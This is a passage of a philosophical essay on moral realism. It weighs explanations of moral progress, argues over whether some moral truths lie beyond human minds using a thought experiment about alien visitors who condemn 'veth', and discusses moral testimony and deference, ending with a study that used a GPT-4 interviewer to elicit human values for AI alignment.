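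Huemer lists nine issues on which attitudes have become more liberal. If each had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512, which would call for an explanation. If one cause moved them all, the chance might be as high as 1 in 2. The real figure must lie somewhere in between, and Hopster gives good reasons to think that the issues were closely connected. Campaigners against racism and sexism borrowed each other's arguments. Countries also put pressure on one another, and negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected most of them. Many were becoming richer and more industrial at the same time, and so faced similar problems.

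Slavery is again an awkward example for Huemer. Hopster cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only after wage labour offered a competitive alternative to forced labour. People had disputed the morality of slavery long before that. A realist can say that these people had already discovered the truth and later became able to act on it. This reply is reasonable, but it means the timing of abolition is not evidence of a moral discovery.

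Hopster also thinks much moral progress comes from *consistency reasoning*. A dog owner who eats meat and condemns dog fighting may have trouble saying why factory farming is any better. She has to find a relevant difference or change one of her views. She needs no insight into independent moral truths to do this, since she is only comparing judgments she already makes. But she could become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is fine, and a tribe could treat everyone alike by treating its own members as badly as it treats strangers. Hopster admits that consistency alone doesn't favour the more generous option. He explains why people so often chose it by cultural pressures and the lessons of history, whereas Huemer explains it by moral insight.

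A different explanation appeals to what people want for themselves. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that liberal values are partly a return to those of nomadic hunter-gatherers, who don't let any man give orders to another and who share the meat of large animals. They live this way because most people dislike being bullied and a small band can gang up on anyone who tries it. Farming made large armies and rigid hierarchies possible, and these kept most people down for thousands of years. When the majority have gained power, they have tended to demand better treatment again. Peace and prosperity then make people more sensitive to violence and more inclined to sympathise with others.

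Cofnas's account explains better than Huemer's who got left out. The American colonists declared that all men are created equal and went on holding slaves. That is odd if they had detected a truth about equality, since they missed its most obvious application, but not if they mainly wanted equality for themselves. Concern for foreigners has also lagged behind concern for fellow citizens. Foreign aid made up less than 1% of the US federal budget, but in a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on it and 6% thought it spent too little. Huemer would reply that favouritism towards one's own group is an especially stubborn bias. He may be right, so the evidence doesn't refute him, but he has to add this claim to explain a pattern that Cofnas's theory already leads us to expect.

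But self-interest can't explain why people have become more concerned about animals, which have no way to protest. Cofnas has to appeal to empathy here, and a realist may answer that empathy is one way people notice moral truths. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because it helped animals care for their relatives and exchange favours. This brings back Street's dilemma about evolved values, so the history doesn't settle whether empathy is a source of moral knowledge.

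Cofnas's story also does not count against every kind of realism. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that it undermines the argument for stance-independent moral facts, but thinks it fits the view that moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest. On that view, societies become more liberal because oppression harms the oppressed and, when they eventually revolt, their oppressors too. People could then discover new moral truths by learning what serves their long-term interests. But these truths would depend on what people want, and it is hard to see how the view could include duties to beings that can never revolt, such as chickens.

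In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that people never disagreed at the most fundamental moral level, contrary to what Huemer and most of his critics assume. He thinks there is strong evidence of agreement across cultures and throughout history. Without initial disagreement, there is no convergence for realism to explain. Sauer can still accept the figures in Huemer's table, because a slaveholder and an abolitionist might both value fairness and disagree about who is entitled to it. If Sauer is right, the history of morality contains many new applications of old values, and it is much harder to find a case in which humans discovered a new basic value.

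### The contingentist challenge

Street's dilemma relied on evolution, and Huemer was right that evolution can't account for changes that took only a few decades. The contingentist dilemma, an argument from 2023, is meant to turn this point against non-naturalists. It has the same form as Street's dilemma but replaces natural selection with upbringing, group loyalty, bias and anything else that shapes moral attitudes without reliably leading people to non-natural moral facts. Its new claim is that no good explanation of moral progress will connect these influences with such facts.

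To support that claim, it applies the standards by which social scientists judge theories. One theory, for example, is that trade makes countries more peaceful by making them think better of each other. This predicts more peace wherever trade grows, so researchers can test it. Huemer's theory doesn't predict when or where somebody will have a moral insight, and an observer can't distinguish a real insight from a mistake. It also adds non-natural facts and a special way of knowing them, which the trade theory doesn't need. Unlike more sceptical arguments, the contingentist dilemma assumes that there has been moral progress. Naturalist realists, Kantian constructivists and quasi-realists such as Blackburn can accept it and still say that slavery really was wrong and that people came to know this.

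The comparison between theories seems fair, but how much follows from it is doubtful. A historian could explain the spread of calculus by describing universities, printing and the needs of navigators, without addressing whether numbers exist. That explanation wouldn't show that mathematicians lack knowledge. But the historian would have to mention that mathematicians had proofs, and a non-naturalist needs to say what plays the role of proof in ethics.

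Another step in the argument is that if people can't know any non-natural moral facts, there are none. Most non-naturalists claim to have some moral knowledge, so they can't easily ignore this step. But nobody who takes unconceived moral truths seriously should accept it as a general rule, because people don't know unconceived truths.

### From known values to unknown ones

The argument from past gaps and the argument from convergence partly undermine each other. If human morality has been improving as reliably as Huemer thinks, people today are in a better position than the Romans were, and past blindness is weaker evidence of blindness now. But the recent agreement on liberal values is less likely to be the result of insight if people are still as blind as they used to be. Huemer expects further progress and doesn't claim that anyone knows the complete moral truth.

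Convergence also concerns values that people already had. Some ancient Stoics thought that all human beings belong to one community, and Buddhists have condemned killing for well over two thousand years. More people now accept such ideas, and they apply them more widely. This doesn't show whether there are values that no one has conceived, just as nearly universal agreement that the earth goes round the sun doesn't show how many planets astronomers have yet to find. The agreement about the earth would be relevant if it showed that astronomers' methods were reliable, because reliable methods that people have used for only a short time will probably yield more discoveries. Huemer's argument could support unconceived values in this indirect way, but only if his explanation of the trend is better than Cofnas's and Hopster's, and so far it doesn't seem to be.

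The rival explanations agree about where people are likely to find more wrongs of a familiar kind. Cofnas holds that groups gain protection when they can demand it or when others sympathise with them. Hopster holds that it helps if they have a voice in moral discussion, so that somebody points out the inconsistency in how others treat them. Huemer expects the remaining errors to be where bias is strongest. These accounts suggest looking first at beings that cannot speak for themselves and that people profit from ignoring, such as farmed animals and future generations.

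None of this makes a wrong like veth much more likely. Carmita Wood knew something was wrong long before she had a name for it, whereas no human had ever objected to the funerals or the rice.

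## Whether some moral truths lie beyond human minds

Suppose non-human visitors tell us that something they call "veth" is wrong. Perhaps no human could have objected to veth before they arrived. A dog can live with a family for years without learning what a mortgage is, and more time wouldn't help. If humans are equally unable to understand veth, the visitors could explain it for centuries and we still wouldn't understand.

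The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. McGinn (1993) builds a theory of philosophy on this distinction in *Problems in Philosophy*. For McGinn, what counts as a mystery always depends on the kind of mind. Another species might easily understand what is a mystery to us, and be baffled by things that human children pick up without effort. Vlerick (2014) points out that people who believe in cognitive closure mean that humans cannot know some things even in principle, not just that those things will remain unknown.

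McGinn imagines people who understand gaps between objects but cannot conceive of gaps inside a solid object. They are deeply puzzled that anyone can cut a stone or squash a loaf, because they cannot grasp the explanation, which is that solids are made of atoms with space between them. McGinn suspects that consciousness and free will puzzle humans for the same sort of reason, and that neither is strange in itself.

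McGinn compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, whose gadgets each suit some jobs and not others. A gadget can sometimes do a job it wasn't made for, so he distinguishes *bias*, which makes a subject hard for a mind, from *closure*, which makes it impossible. Someone born with damage to the brain's language centre might still learn a language slowly, by working out its grammar as a linguist would. Humans might similarly have trouble with veth only because they are trying to reason out what the visitors simply feel.

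### What McGinn says about ethics

McGinn classes ethical and political questions as "issues", not mysteries. People may dispute issues, and no scientific theory is suited to answer them. His book is mainly about the mind, and he leaves open whether his approach extends further.

Elsewhere McGinn is optimistic about moral knowledge. *In and out of the mind*, his review of a book by Hilary Putnam, sets out Chomsky's idea that people acquire ethics much as they acquire language, with little instruction and fairly uniform results. On this model, science is a lucky by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and ethics has "the securer basis in our cognitive architecture". In a chapter on ethical knowledge, McGinn goes further and treats moral truths as innate and *a priori*, on a par with logic and mathematics.

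The comparison with language can also support the opposite conclusion. McGinn accepts that a child's readiness to learn human languages comes with a bias against languages with a different structure. If people have an ethical faculty of the same kind, they will learn human morality easily and may be very bad at learning any other. The similarity of moral codes around the world would then show what human minds are built to accept, but not how much of morality they can understand.

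McGinn's explanation of why minds have limits also seems to apply to ethics. His later essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized* suggests that mental capacities use a lot of resources and that evolution rarely produces one that doesn't help an animal survive. The essay lists "emotional closure", although its examples are people who can't summon the compassion they should feel, and who presumably know they should feel it. If McGinn is right about evolution, humans would be likely to miss moral truths with no bearing on survival, as they would on Enoch's account. But McGinn allows that useful abilities have by-products, and advanced mathematics is presumably one of them. Unless someone shows that grasping such moral truths couldn't be another, his argument gives only a reason to suspect that humans miss them. Pérez also finds McGinn's arguments from a mind made up of separate faculties inconclusive.

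McGinn's theory is much better suited to the question of how wrongness can exist at all. He holds that philosophers faced with a mystery tend to move between four positions. They reduce the puzzling thing to something ordinary, accept it as a brute fact, explain it by something supernatural, or deny that it exists. Naturalist realists, many non-naturalists, divine command theorists and error theorists respectively take these positions about wrongness. If McGinn is right about what this pattern indicates, humans may never understand how wrongness fits into the world. They might still know very well which acts are wrong, just as people who can't explain consciousness know when they are in pain.

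In a footnote, McGinn comes closer to describing a normative truth that humans can't grasp. He suggests that people might understand exactly how they come to have their beliefs and yet be unable to grasp the principles that *justify* those beliefs. By analogy, humans might know everything about what veth does, and to whom, without being able to grasp the principle that makes it wrong.

### Stating a truth without feeling its force

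In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understanding". If an answer never comes to seem intuitive to someone, that doesn't show that she can't *represent* it, which would mean having a true theory of the matter. Physicists, for example, can write down the theory of quantum mechanics and make extremely accurate predictions with it, though many admit that they can't picture what it describes.

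People can also extend what they can represent. They can't see ultraviolet light, but they can build detectors for it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science*, argue that people can combine such aids in endlessly many ways, so anyone who claims a mystery is beyond human minds should show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it. That is a lot to ask, since nobody can survey every possible combination. But they are right that we can conclude very little from the limits of an unaided brain.

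Suppose the visitors gave humans a device that lights up whenever an act is veth and shows how serious it is. Humans could pass laws against veth, redesign their funerals, and decide when avoiding it would burden the mourners too much. They could state that veth is wrong and draw conclusions from that. In one sense they would be using a moral truth whose force they had never felt, like someone with no sense of smell who relies on a gas alarm.

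Whether they would really *believe* that veth is wrong depends partly on the dispute about moral motivation. Externalists can say that they would. Internalists think moral belief requires some motivation, but a general wish to avoid doing wrong might supply it, even in people who felt nothing about veth itself. Sensibility theorists are harder to satisfy, because they think these people have learned what the visitors apply a word to without grasping what it means. The distinction between representing a truth and finding it intuitive therefore helps most if the content of moral truths doesn't depend on emotions.

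The people with the device also couldn't tell if it was faulty. People would eventually discover that a gas alarm was broken when it failed to warn them of a leak that caused an explosion, but a veth detector could respond to the wrong funerals without ever causing anything that humans would notice.

Conversely, humans may be following some moral principles that none of them will ever be able to formulate. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and McGinn notes that they reasoned validly before Aristotle wrote down any logic. He thinks there may be rules behind our reasoning that nobody could ever make explicit. Ethics may be similar. Veth can't be an example of such a principle, since humans had been ignoring it completely.

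### Emotions that nobody could have together

Sensibility theorists think moral truths are accessible only through emotions. If so, every mind, including the visitors', may be limited in which moral truths it can learn. Hunt thinks that not even an ideal person could learn them all, because of limits on which emotions one person can have.

Some emotions exclude each other. Fear involves looking out for danger and wanting to run, and someone who feels safe does neither, so nobody can fully feel both at once. Hunt thinks the same is true of joviality and reverence, though people at a wake may feel both. Holding one belief rarely prevents someone from holding another in this way, and people keep their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. Even while he is asleep, John believes that Copernicus was Polish. But if he hasn't felt envious for two years, it would be odd to say that he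 has had a dormant envy all that time.

The natural reply is that an ideal person could feel the emotions one after another and remember what each had taught. Hunt gives three reasons to doubt this:

- *Some emotional experiences change a person's character.* In J.-K. Huysmans's novel *Against Nature*, a rich man pays for a poor boy to visit a brothel every fortnight, hoping that the boy will come to need pleasures he can't afford and turn to crime. Whatever the boy learned from this would colour the rest of his life, and a lifelong celibate would learn different things. Nobody can live both lives.
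- *Some truths may take a long pattern of emotions to learn*, so a single episode of each wouldn't be enough.
- *Some truths may not survive in memory.* Perhaps people fully grasp them only at the moment when they think they are about to die.

Hunt also cites Seneca's remark that a benefactor should consider whether the receiver is a superior, an inferior or an equal. If a different feeling suits each position, nobody could have all three feelings towards the same gift.

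Very plausibly, nobody could have every emotional experience, but it is less clear that each experience reveals a moral truth of its own. The boy and the celibate might both know that it is vile to corrupt a child, and the boy might just know it more vividly. Truths that fade when the moment passes are hard to tell apart from moods that merely felt like insights.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that any particular truth is beyond humans. Hunt accepts that humans might collectively know every moral truth, with each person knowing a small part, much as no single chemist knows all of chemistry. But the argument does suggest that a truth could also go unconceived because nobody has yet lived the kind of life that reveals it. It also suggests that learning about veth could mean giving up something valuable. If the emotion that veth merits were incompatible with, say, ordinary affection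 for one's children, a human who could feel that emotion might be wise to refuse to feel it.

### A proof that some truths are unknowable

There is also a short proof that nobody can know every truth. It works for any true statement *p* that nobody ever knows:

1. Suppose that *p* is true and that nobody ever knows it.
2. Then "*p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*" is also true.
3. Suppose that somebody could know this longer statement. She would then know both halves of it, so she would know *p*.
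4. But people can know only what is true, so the second half would be true as well, and nobody would know *p*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. So the longer statement is true, but nobody could know it.

Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963, in a paper about the logic of value concepts. The argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that all truths are knowable, because it implies that if they are, they are all already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives Michael Dummett and Charles Sanders Peirce as examples of philosophers who held that all truths are knowable.

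If veth is wrong and no human or visitor ever finds out, then nobody could know that "veth is wrong, and nobody ever knows that it is". Somebody could still learn that veth is wrong, but that would make the second half of the statement false. The same argument applies to the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head. The clause about knowledge makes the longer statement unknowable, so the proof gives no reason to think that any moral principle is unknowable. At most, it prevents philosophers from dismissing unknowable moral truths on the ground that every truth is knowable.

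The argument also has a weak point at step 3, as Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2025) explain in *Unknowable truths*. Fitch got the argument from an anonymous referee's report that the logician Alonzo Church wrote in 1945, and Church himself doubted this step. He thought somebody might believe a two-part statement without believing each part, since "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Goodsell and colleagues agree, and offer new arguments that don't need this step.

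One argument that some truths are unknowable uses a true statement, A, that settles everything else that is true, so that A could hold only in a situation exactly like ours. The statement "either A, or nobody ever knows anything and the sun's mass is exactly *x* kilograms" is then true, because A is. If somebody could know this statement, then in that possible situation somebody would know something, so the second half would be false and A would have to be true. That situation would therefore be exactly like ours, so somebody *actually* knows the statement. The same reasoning applies for every value of *x*. But unless there is an all-knowing being, nobody knows some of these statements, so those statements are unknowable.

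Goodsell and colleagues also mention a simpler consideration, closer to McGinn's concerns. Suppose that no mind above a certain level of sophistication ever exists. Then there are probably some very detailed truths about the physical world that only such a mind could know, and that imply that no such mind exists. The existence of a mind able to know one of these truths would make it false. But these truths are about physics and are closed to everyone. Veth is supposed to be closed to humans and open to the visitors, and no proof in logic will establish that.

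### Whether an alien way of thinking makes sense

Donald Davidson would have objected to the idea of a species whose whole way of thinking is beyond us. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we can't make sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours. To treat a creature's noises as a language, we have to suppose that some of them are true. But we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concluded that we have no clear idea of a sentence that is true but untranslatable.

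He also thought that translators must assume the speakers are mostly right, since otherwise the translators couldn't work out what any word means. If they still can't translate a few sentences, they may say either that the speakers have an unfamiliar concept or that the speakers have strange beliefs, and nothing forces them to choose one explanation over the other.

Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* that reality may extend beyond what we can conceive. He imagined a world in which everyone permanently has a mental age of nine. These people could talk to each other and learn a good deal, but they could never understand general relativity. If a philosopher among them argued that it makes no sense to speak of things they can't conceive, he would be wrong. Likewise, some more capable species might understand things that humans never could.

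A follower of Davidson can answer that we understand this example only because we can say, in our own language, what the nine-year-olds are missing. That is true, but if one of them suspected that there was more to the world, she would be right, even though she couldn't say what it was. Nagel seems to have the stronger argument here.

McGinn goes further than Nagel needs to. He suggests that human genes, which contain instructions for building conscious brains, may already contain the solution to the problem of consciousness in a form that no human language can express. But instructions can work without including an explanation of why they work. Even if he is right about consciousness, genes could build a creature with a conscience without containing any information about whether that conscience was correct.

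Davidson's main argument doesn't apply to veth, because humans have translated nearly everything else the visitors say. His point about the few sentences that resist translation is a bigger problem. Humans could keep treating veth as a superstition about rice, and the translators might have no way to show that it is a concept humans lack.

### Which missing concepts people could build

People can build a new concept by defining it in terms of concepts they already have, as with "prime number", or by noticing that a set of familiar experiences belong together, as the women at Cornell did. They can also describe what something does before they know what it is, as biologists did with genes long before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Concepts formed in these ways can be very far from common sense. Shalizi's Notebooks entry considers whether the true ethical concepts might be as remote from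 everyday ones as quantum mechanics is from "solid" and "push". Physicists did get from everyday concepts to quantum mechanics, but they could use experiments to find out which of their invented concepts were useful.

McGinn's people who can't conceive of gaps inside objects are a harder case, since they already have the concepts of a gap and of the inside of a thing. He stipulates that a quirk stops them from combining the two. Humans may have quirks like this, but a species that can combine words freely can at least *say* "a gap inside a stone", even if its members can't imagine one, and that may be enough for them to start doing chemistry.

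Sometimes people have the concepts and lack only the computing power. Shalizi imagines that the right act is whichever has the best consequences until the end of time, including those nobody could foresee. Anyone can understand this principle, but no human could work out what it requires.

The concepts that people can't build from others are those that depend on having a particular kind of experience. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red light has a longer wavelength than blue, but no combination of her other concepts will tell her what red looks like. Bertrand Russell held that we understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything it is composed of. This is too strict because, as McGinn notes, it would prevent blind people from understanding propositions about red. If veth merits an emotion that humans can't have, people could still form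 the concept of "whatever the visitors feel at those funerals" and use it to discuss the feeling, and even to legislate about it, without knowing what it was like.

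## Whether a moral truth can be taken on another being's word

Humans who cannot see what is wrong with veth might still believe on the visitors' word that it is wrong. They would then be relying on moral testimony, which is another's word that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Suppose the translators have established that both species mean the same thing by "wrong". If the visitors warned that two common cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, people would stop mixing them, and nobody would complain that they hadn't worked out the chemistry themselves. Many philosophers think it would be odd, or even wrong, to accept the report about veth in the same way.

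### Why moral deference seems odd

In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath, a philosopher, describes a man who knows the facts about factory farming. Eating meat seems fine to him, but his wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her and gives it up. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says his wife told him eating meat is wrong. This answer is stranger than saying he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

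McGrath points out that relying on others about morality often seems fine. A student may accept a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst, because the historian knows what each did. Someone in a quarrel may ask a stranger which side is being unfair, because her own stake in it makes her a poor judge. The odd cases are those of *pure* deference, in which a person adopts someone else's moral view despite having the relevant facts and no special reason to distrust her own judgment.

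In 2011 McGrath turned this into a puzzle for realists, which *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out roughly as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

Relativists can easily explain the suspicion of moral deference. If moral truth varies with each person's values, adopting someone else's moral opinion is like deciding to enjoy a food because someone else finds it tasty. McGrath does not draw the anti-realist conclusion. She thinks moral deference is not wrong in principle, and that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring to others, just as they can gain knowledge of physics by deferring to a physicist.

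The article on epistemic peers argues that the puzzle also affects Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard, who think that moral questions have the same answers for everyone. Its solution is that in pure cases the two people have the same evidence and are equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. In any subject, it would be odd for one of two equally good judges simply to adopt the other's answer. If this is right, believing the visitors should seem less odd than believing one's wife, since the visitors may have experiences or abilities that humans lack.

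Paulina Sliwa suggests that some of the standard examples seem odd only because the ignorance in them is disturbing. We would worry about an adult who had to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people, even before anyone answered him. But no human knew about veth, so having to ask about it isn't disturbing.

### What understanding adds to true belief

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a different explanation, which does apply to the visitors. She thinks morality calls for moral understanding, a grasp of why a moral claim is true, and that testimony usually can't pass this on. Suppose it is wrong to read your sister's diary because she trusted you to leave it alone. On Hills's account, you understand why it is wrong only if, in the right sort of circumstances, you can:

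1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in your own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong from the fact that she trusted you;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as when a friend leaves you with his unlocked phone;
5. give the right reason when you know only that reading the diary is wrong; and
6. give the right reason when you know only that looking through the phone is wrong.

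These abilities are more like knowing how to swim than knowing a fact, so people must develop them through practice. They let people judge new cases correctly, and Hills thinks they also affect how much credit an action deserves. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who means well but gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. His action is right, but he does not act for the reasons that make it right, so in her view it lacks moral worth.

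Humans who avoided veth on the visitors' word would be like this last shopkeeper. Even if they had a device that lit up whenever an act was veth, they could tell whether a new funeral was veth only by looking at the light.

It doesn't follow that they should ignore the visitors. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that people would not necessarily understand more if they disregarded it. This reply seems especially strong for veth, because a human who rejects the report understands veth no better than one who accepts it and, if the report is true, also has a false belief.

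Hills accepts much of this. Someone who can't stop at one glass of wine, as a temperate person would, may do better not to start. Similarly, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone reliable and do as they say. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but recognises only blatant cases of it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Humans may be in Peter's position with veth, although Peter can recognise blatant sexism and so has some idea of what the women are talking about.

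In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If Sliwa is right, even a complete explanation of veth might not be enough for humans to understand it.

Robert Howell worries instead about what deference does to a person's character. A virtuous person's beliefs and feelings fit together, but a belief held only on testimony may be unconnected to the person's feelings or other moral beliefs. Hills answers that the belief could be a first step, and that these connections might follow. This leaves open how people come to care about something they know only from others.

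### Avoiding the risk of doing wrong

In *Moral Deference*, the robust realist David Enoch argues that people must minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal, and that deferring to a moral expert can therefore be admirable and even obligatory. Suppose a doctor faces 100 hard decisions about dying patients. She would get 70 right by her own judgment, while a colleague would get 90 right. If she insists on deciding for herself, she will make 20 more wrong decisions than if she deferred to her colleague, and her patients will bear the consequences.

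Enoch's argument is about what to do, so people could act on it before they believed the visitors. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that veth is a grave wrong has good reason to end her conversations differently, because she gives up almost nothing by doing so. The rice case is harder, since giving up a way of growing it might leave people hungry, and then other things are not equal. There also has to be some evidence for the accusation. Otherwise anybody could control other people by inventing grave wrongs, and a second species might claim that it was wrong to *avoid* veth.

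Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about deference even when it is justified. He explains this by the emotions that usually go with moral judgments, which respond to the particular things that are good or bad. For example, a decent person is upset by a child's pain, and not just by the thought that something wrong is happening. Someone who knows of veth only through the visitors can be upset only by that thought.

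### How to recognise a moral expert

People can defer to an expert only if they have some idea who the experts are. McGrath doubts that anyone can currently identify them on controversial moral questions. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her remark that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is getting things right. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains, but there is no similar check on a bishop or a professor of ethics. McGrath adds that philosophers have studied moral questions thoroughly without coming to agree. She allows that there could be moral experts, but thinks that even they couldn't tell that they were experts.

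Michael Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian, for instance, might look for someone good at predicting consequences, while a sensibility theorist might look for someone with refined emotions.

Treating everyone's moral judgment as equally good can't be a sensible way to settle a disagreement between species, because it would let the more numerous one decide. Sherman points out that people who regard everyone's judgment as equally good, and give their equals' opinions the same weight as their own, must conclude that they are probably wrong whenever a large majority disagrees with them. If 50 billion visitors condemned veth, 8 billion humans would have to give in.

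People can sometimes discredit a judge even when they can't identify an expert. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman notes that no independent check shows that money distorts moral views, but money is known to distort people's views on other subjects. Humans could likewise ask whether the visitors would profit if humans changed how they grow rice. If the visitors had nothing to gain, humans would have one less reason to distrust them, but disinterested judges can be wrong too.

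### What could support trust in a non-human informant

The most obvious test is to ask the visitors 100 moral questions whose answers humans are sure of, such as whether parents may sell their children, and see how often their answers match ours. A visitor who thought selling children was fine would rightly lose most people's trust.

But suppose humans are wrong about five of the 100 cases. A perfect informant would score 95, and one that merely repeated human opinions would score 100. The test is useful for rejecting very bad informants, but a good informant loses a point for each human mistake it notices. An informant could also pass by studying human books, and its score would then be little evidence of whether it could judge a new case.

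People can learn from a disagreement with an informant if they have other reasons to trust it. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips 2020), a review of McGrath's book of the same name, describes a case in which you discover that someone you think morally upright regularly does something you consider seriously wrong. It may be reasonable to become less sure that the act is wrong, by an amount that depends on how sure you were. If the visitors answer nine moral questions in ten correctly, and they deny something you were 60% sure of, you should now be about 14% sure of it. If you had been 99% sure, you should still be about 92% sure.

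So even a very reliable informant could rarely correct people's firmest moral beliefs. Correction is a little easier in the case of Veth, because nobody had ever considered whether those funerals were wrong, and people should probably be less sure of an assumption than of a judgment they have tested. However, nobody knows that the visitors are right nine times in ten, and people will have a reason to lower that estimate each time the visitors contradict a settled case.

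Humans might also be able to follow part of the visitors' argument. Suppose it has ten steps, and human philosophers check the first seven and find no mistake. This is some evidence that the other three are sound, as it would be if a mathematician had checked most of a long proof. The visitors could also take questions and adapt their explanation to their listeners. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that such cooperative testimony, unlike a bare verdict, can be a source of moral understanding.

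The steps of an argument that humans can't follow may be unlike the ones they can. The first seven steps might describe what happens at a funeral, and the eighth, which they can't follow, might be the reason it matters. An argument is also less persuasive when its conclusion contradicts a settled moral judgment. If someone presents a clever argument that torturing people for fun is permissible, most of us will conclude that one of its premises is false, even if we can't say which. This is usually wise, but it would also lead us to reject a sound argument for a shocking truth.

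Finally, people could *change their view and see whether they endorse the change*. Volunteers might live by the visitors' rule for ten years and then say whether they see something they had missed. People treat such reports as evidence. If someone used to mock her deaf neighbour, stopped after getting to know him, and says she has improved, she is probably right.

People who join cults also say that they have begun to see clearly. If the change contradicts a settled case, those who have not changed will think it has corrupted the volunteers, while the volunteers will think they now see something everyone else misses. The volunteers can't settle this by consulting their new judgment, because its reliability is in dispute. It would help if they had approved of each step in advance, but as Ridge's discussion of improvement suggests, a person can take a series of steps that each look like improvements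 and end up with views that would have appalled them at the start.

A better test would prevent the visitors from influencing the result. They could write down their answers to 50 moral questions that humans are still arguing about and seal them for 50 years. If humans debated the questions among themselves and ended up agreeing with most of the sealed answers, the visitors would have a record of reaching those answers before we did. They might only be good at predicting human opinion, so the test supports trust in their moral judgment only if human opinion tends to improve. The test also can't directly check any moral truth that humans would never reach without help.

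None of these checks is close to conclusive for a truth that contradicts what people are surest of, but they could justify a good deal of trust on questions where human opinion is weak or divided. Someone with that trust could reasonably take the visitors' word about the conversations while refusing to take it about torture.

### A telegraph that answers every moral question

In *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality*, Erdur imagines that whenever people ask a moral question, the right answer arrives at once, as if by telegraph. This would be like having an informant they could trust completely. Someone asks what she should do about a man in danger and receives the answer "Let him die". She asks whether it matters that he put himself in that situation, and learns that it doesn't. If a stranger asked her for money, she could ask whether she should help without even looking at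 him.

Erdur thinks realists should regard this as moral heaven, because people would have all the truths that moral inquiry seeks. But she thinks people would still lack wakefulness, an open and attentive encounter with life and other people, which she considers essential to moral success. She concludes that realism is morally objectionable because it promotes an ideal that people could achieve while half asleep.

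Erdur accepts that people have to act, sometimes quickly, but thinks they should never consider a moral question closed. She doesn't extend her argument to science. She sees no moral objection to hoping that someone will reveal all the laws of nature, even though that might leave scientists with nothing to discover.

Realists can reply that they value wakefulness too. Erdur answers that this would make little sense once people had the correct answer, since they would have no reason to keep examining the situation. Realists might instead recommend wakefulness only for questions with no objective answer. But many realists also say that moral inquiry matters because it has objective answers, so they would be recommending wakefulness only for questions that are trivial by their own standard.

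Her first answer is less convincing. A nurse may know which treatment a patient needs and still have good reason to look at him and listen. Attention is part of treating someone well, as well as a way to find out what to do. A realist can count this among the moral truths, and say that anyone who asked the telegraph whether she should look at the stranger would learn that she should. Hills can add that a person who received every answer this way might still lack the abilities that make up moral understanding.

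Showing that realism is morally objectionable also doesn't show that it is false. Erdur tries to connect the two by claiming that there can't be morally inconvenient facts about morality, because what moral truth is depends on the morally best way to think of it. Most realists will reject this. They think moral truths might be unwelcome in many ways, and that one might be that someone could learn them without effort.

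Erdur's example is still a good warning against treating the visitors as an oracle. But a single report need not make people less attentive, since someone who heard that certain funerals were gravely wrong would probably watch the next one closely.

### The moral graph study

One early experiment bears on whether people can judge a value to be wiser than their own. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) sought a way to choose the values that should guide AI systems. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In the second, a parent asked about their ten-year-old, who refused to do his homework. In the third, someone asked what weapons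 the January 6 rioters had used.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond. To get past slogans, it asked what people had paid attention to in their own choices, and it summarised the result on a "values card". The study defines a value as a set of things that people attend to when choosing because those things matter in themselves. For example, looking for a quiet restaurant for dinner with an old friend because you cherish intimacy reflects a value. You also need the restaurant to be open, but that matters only as a means.

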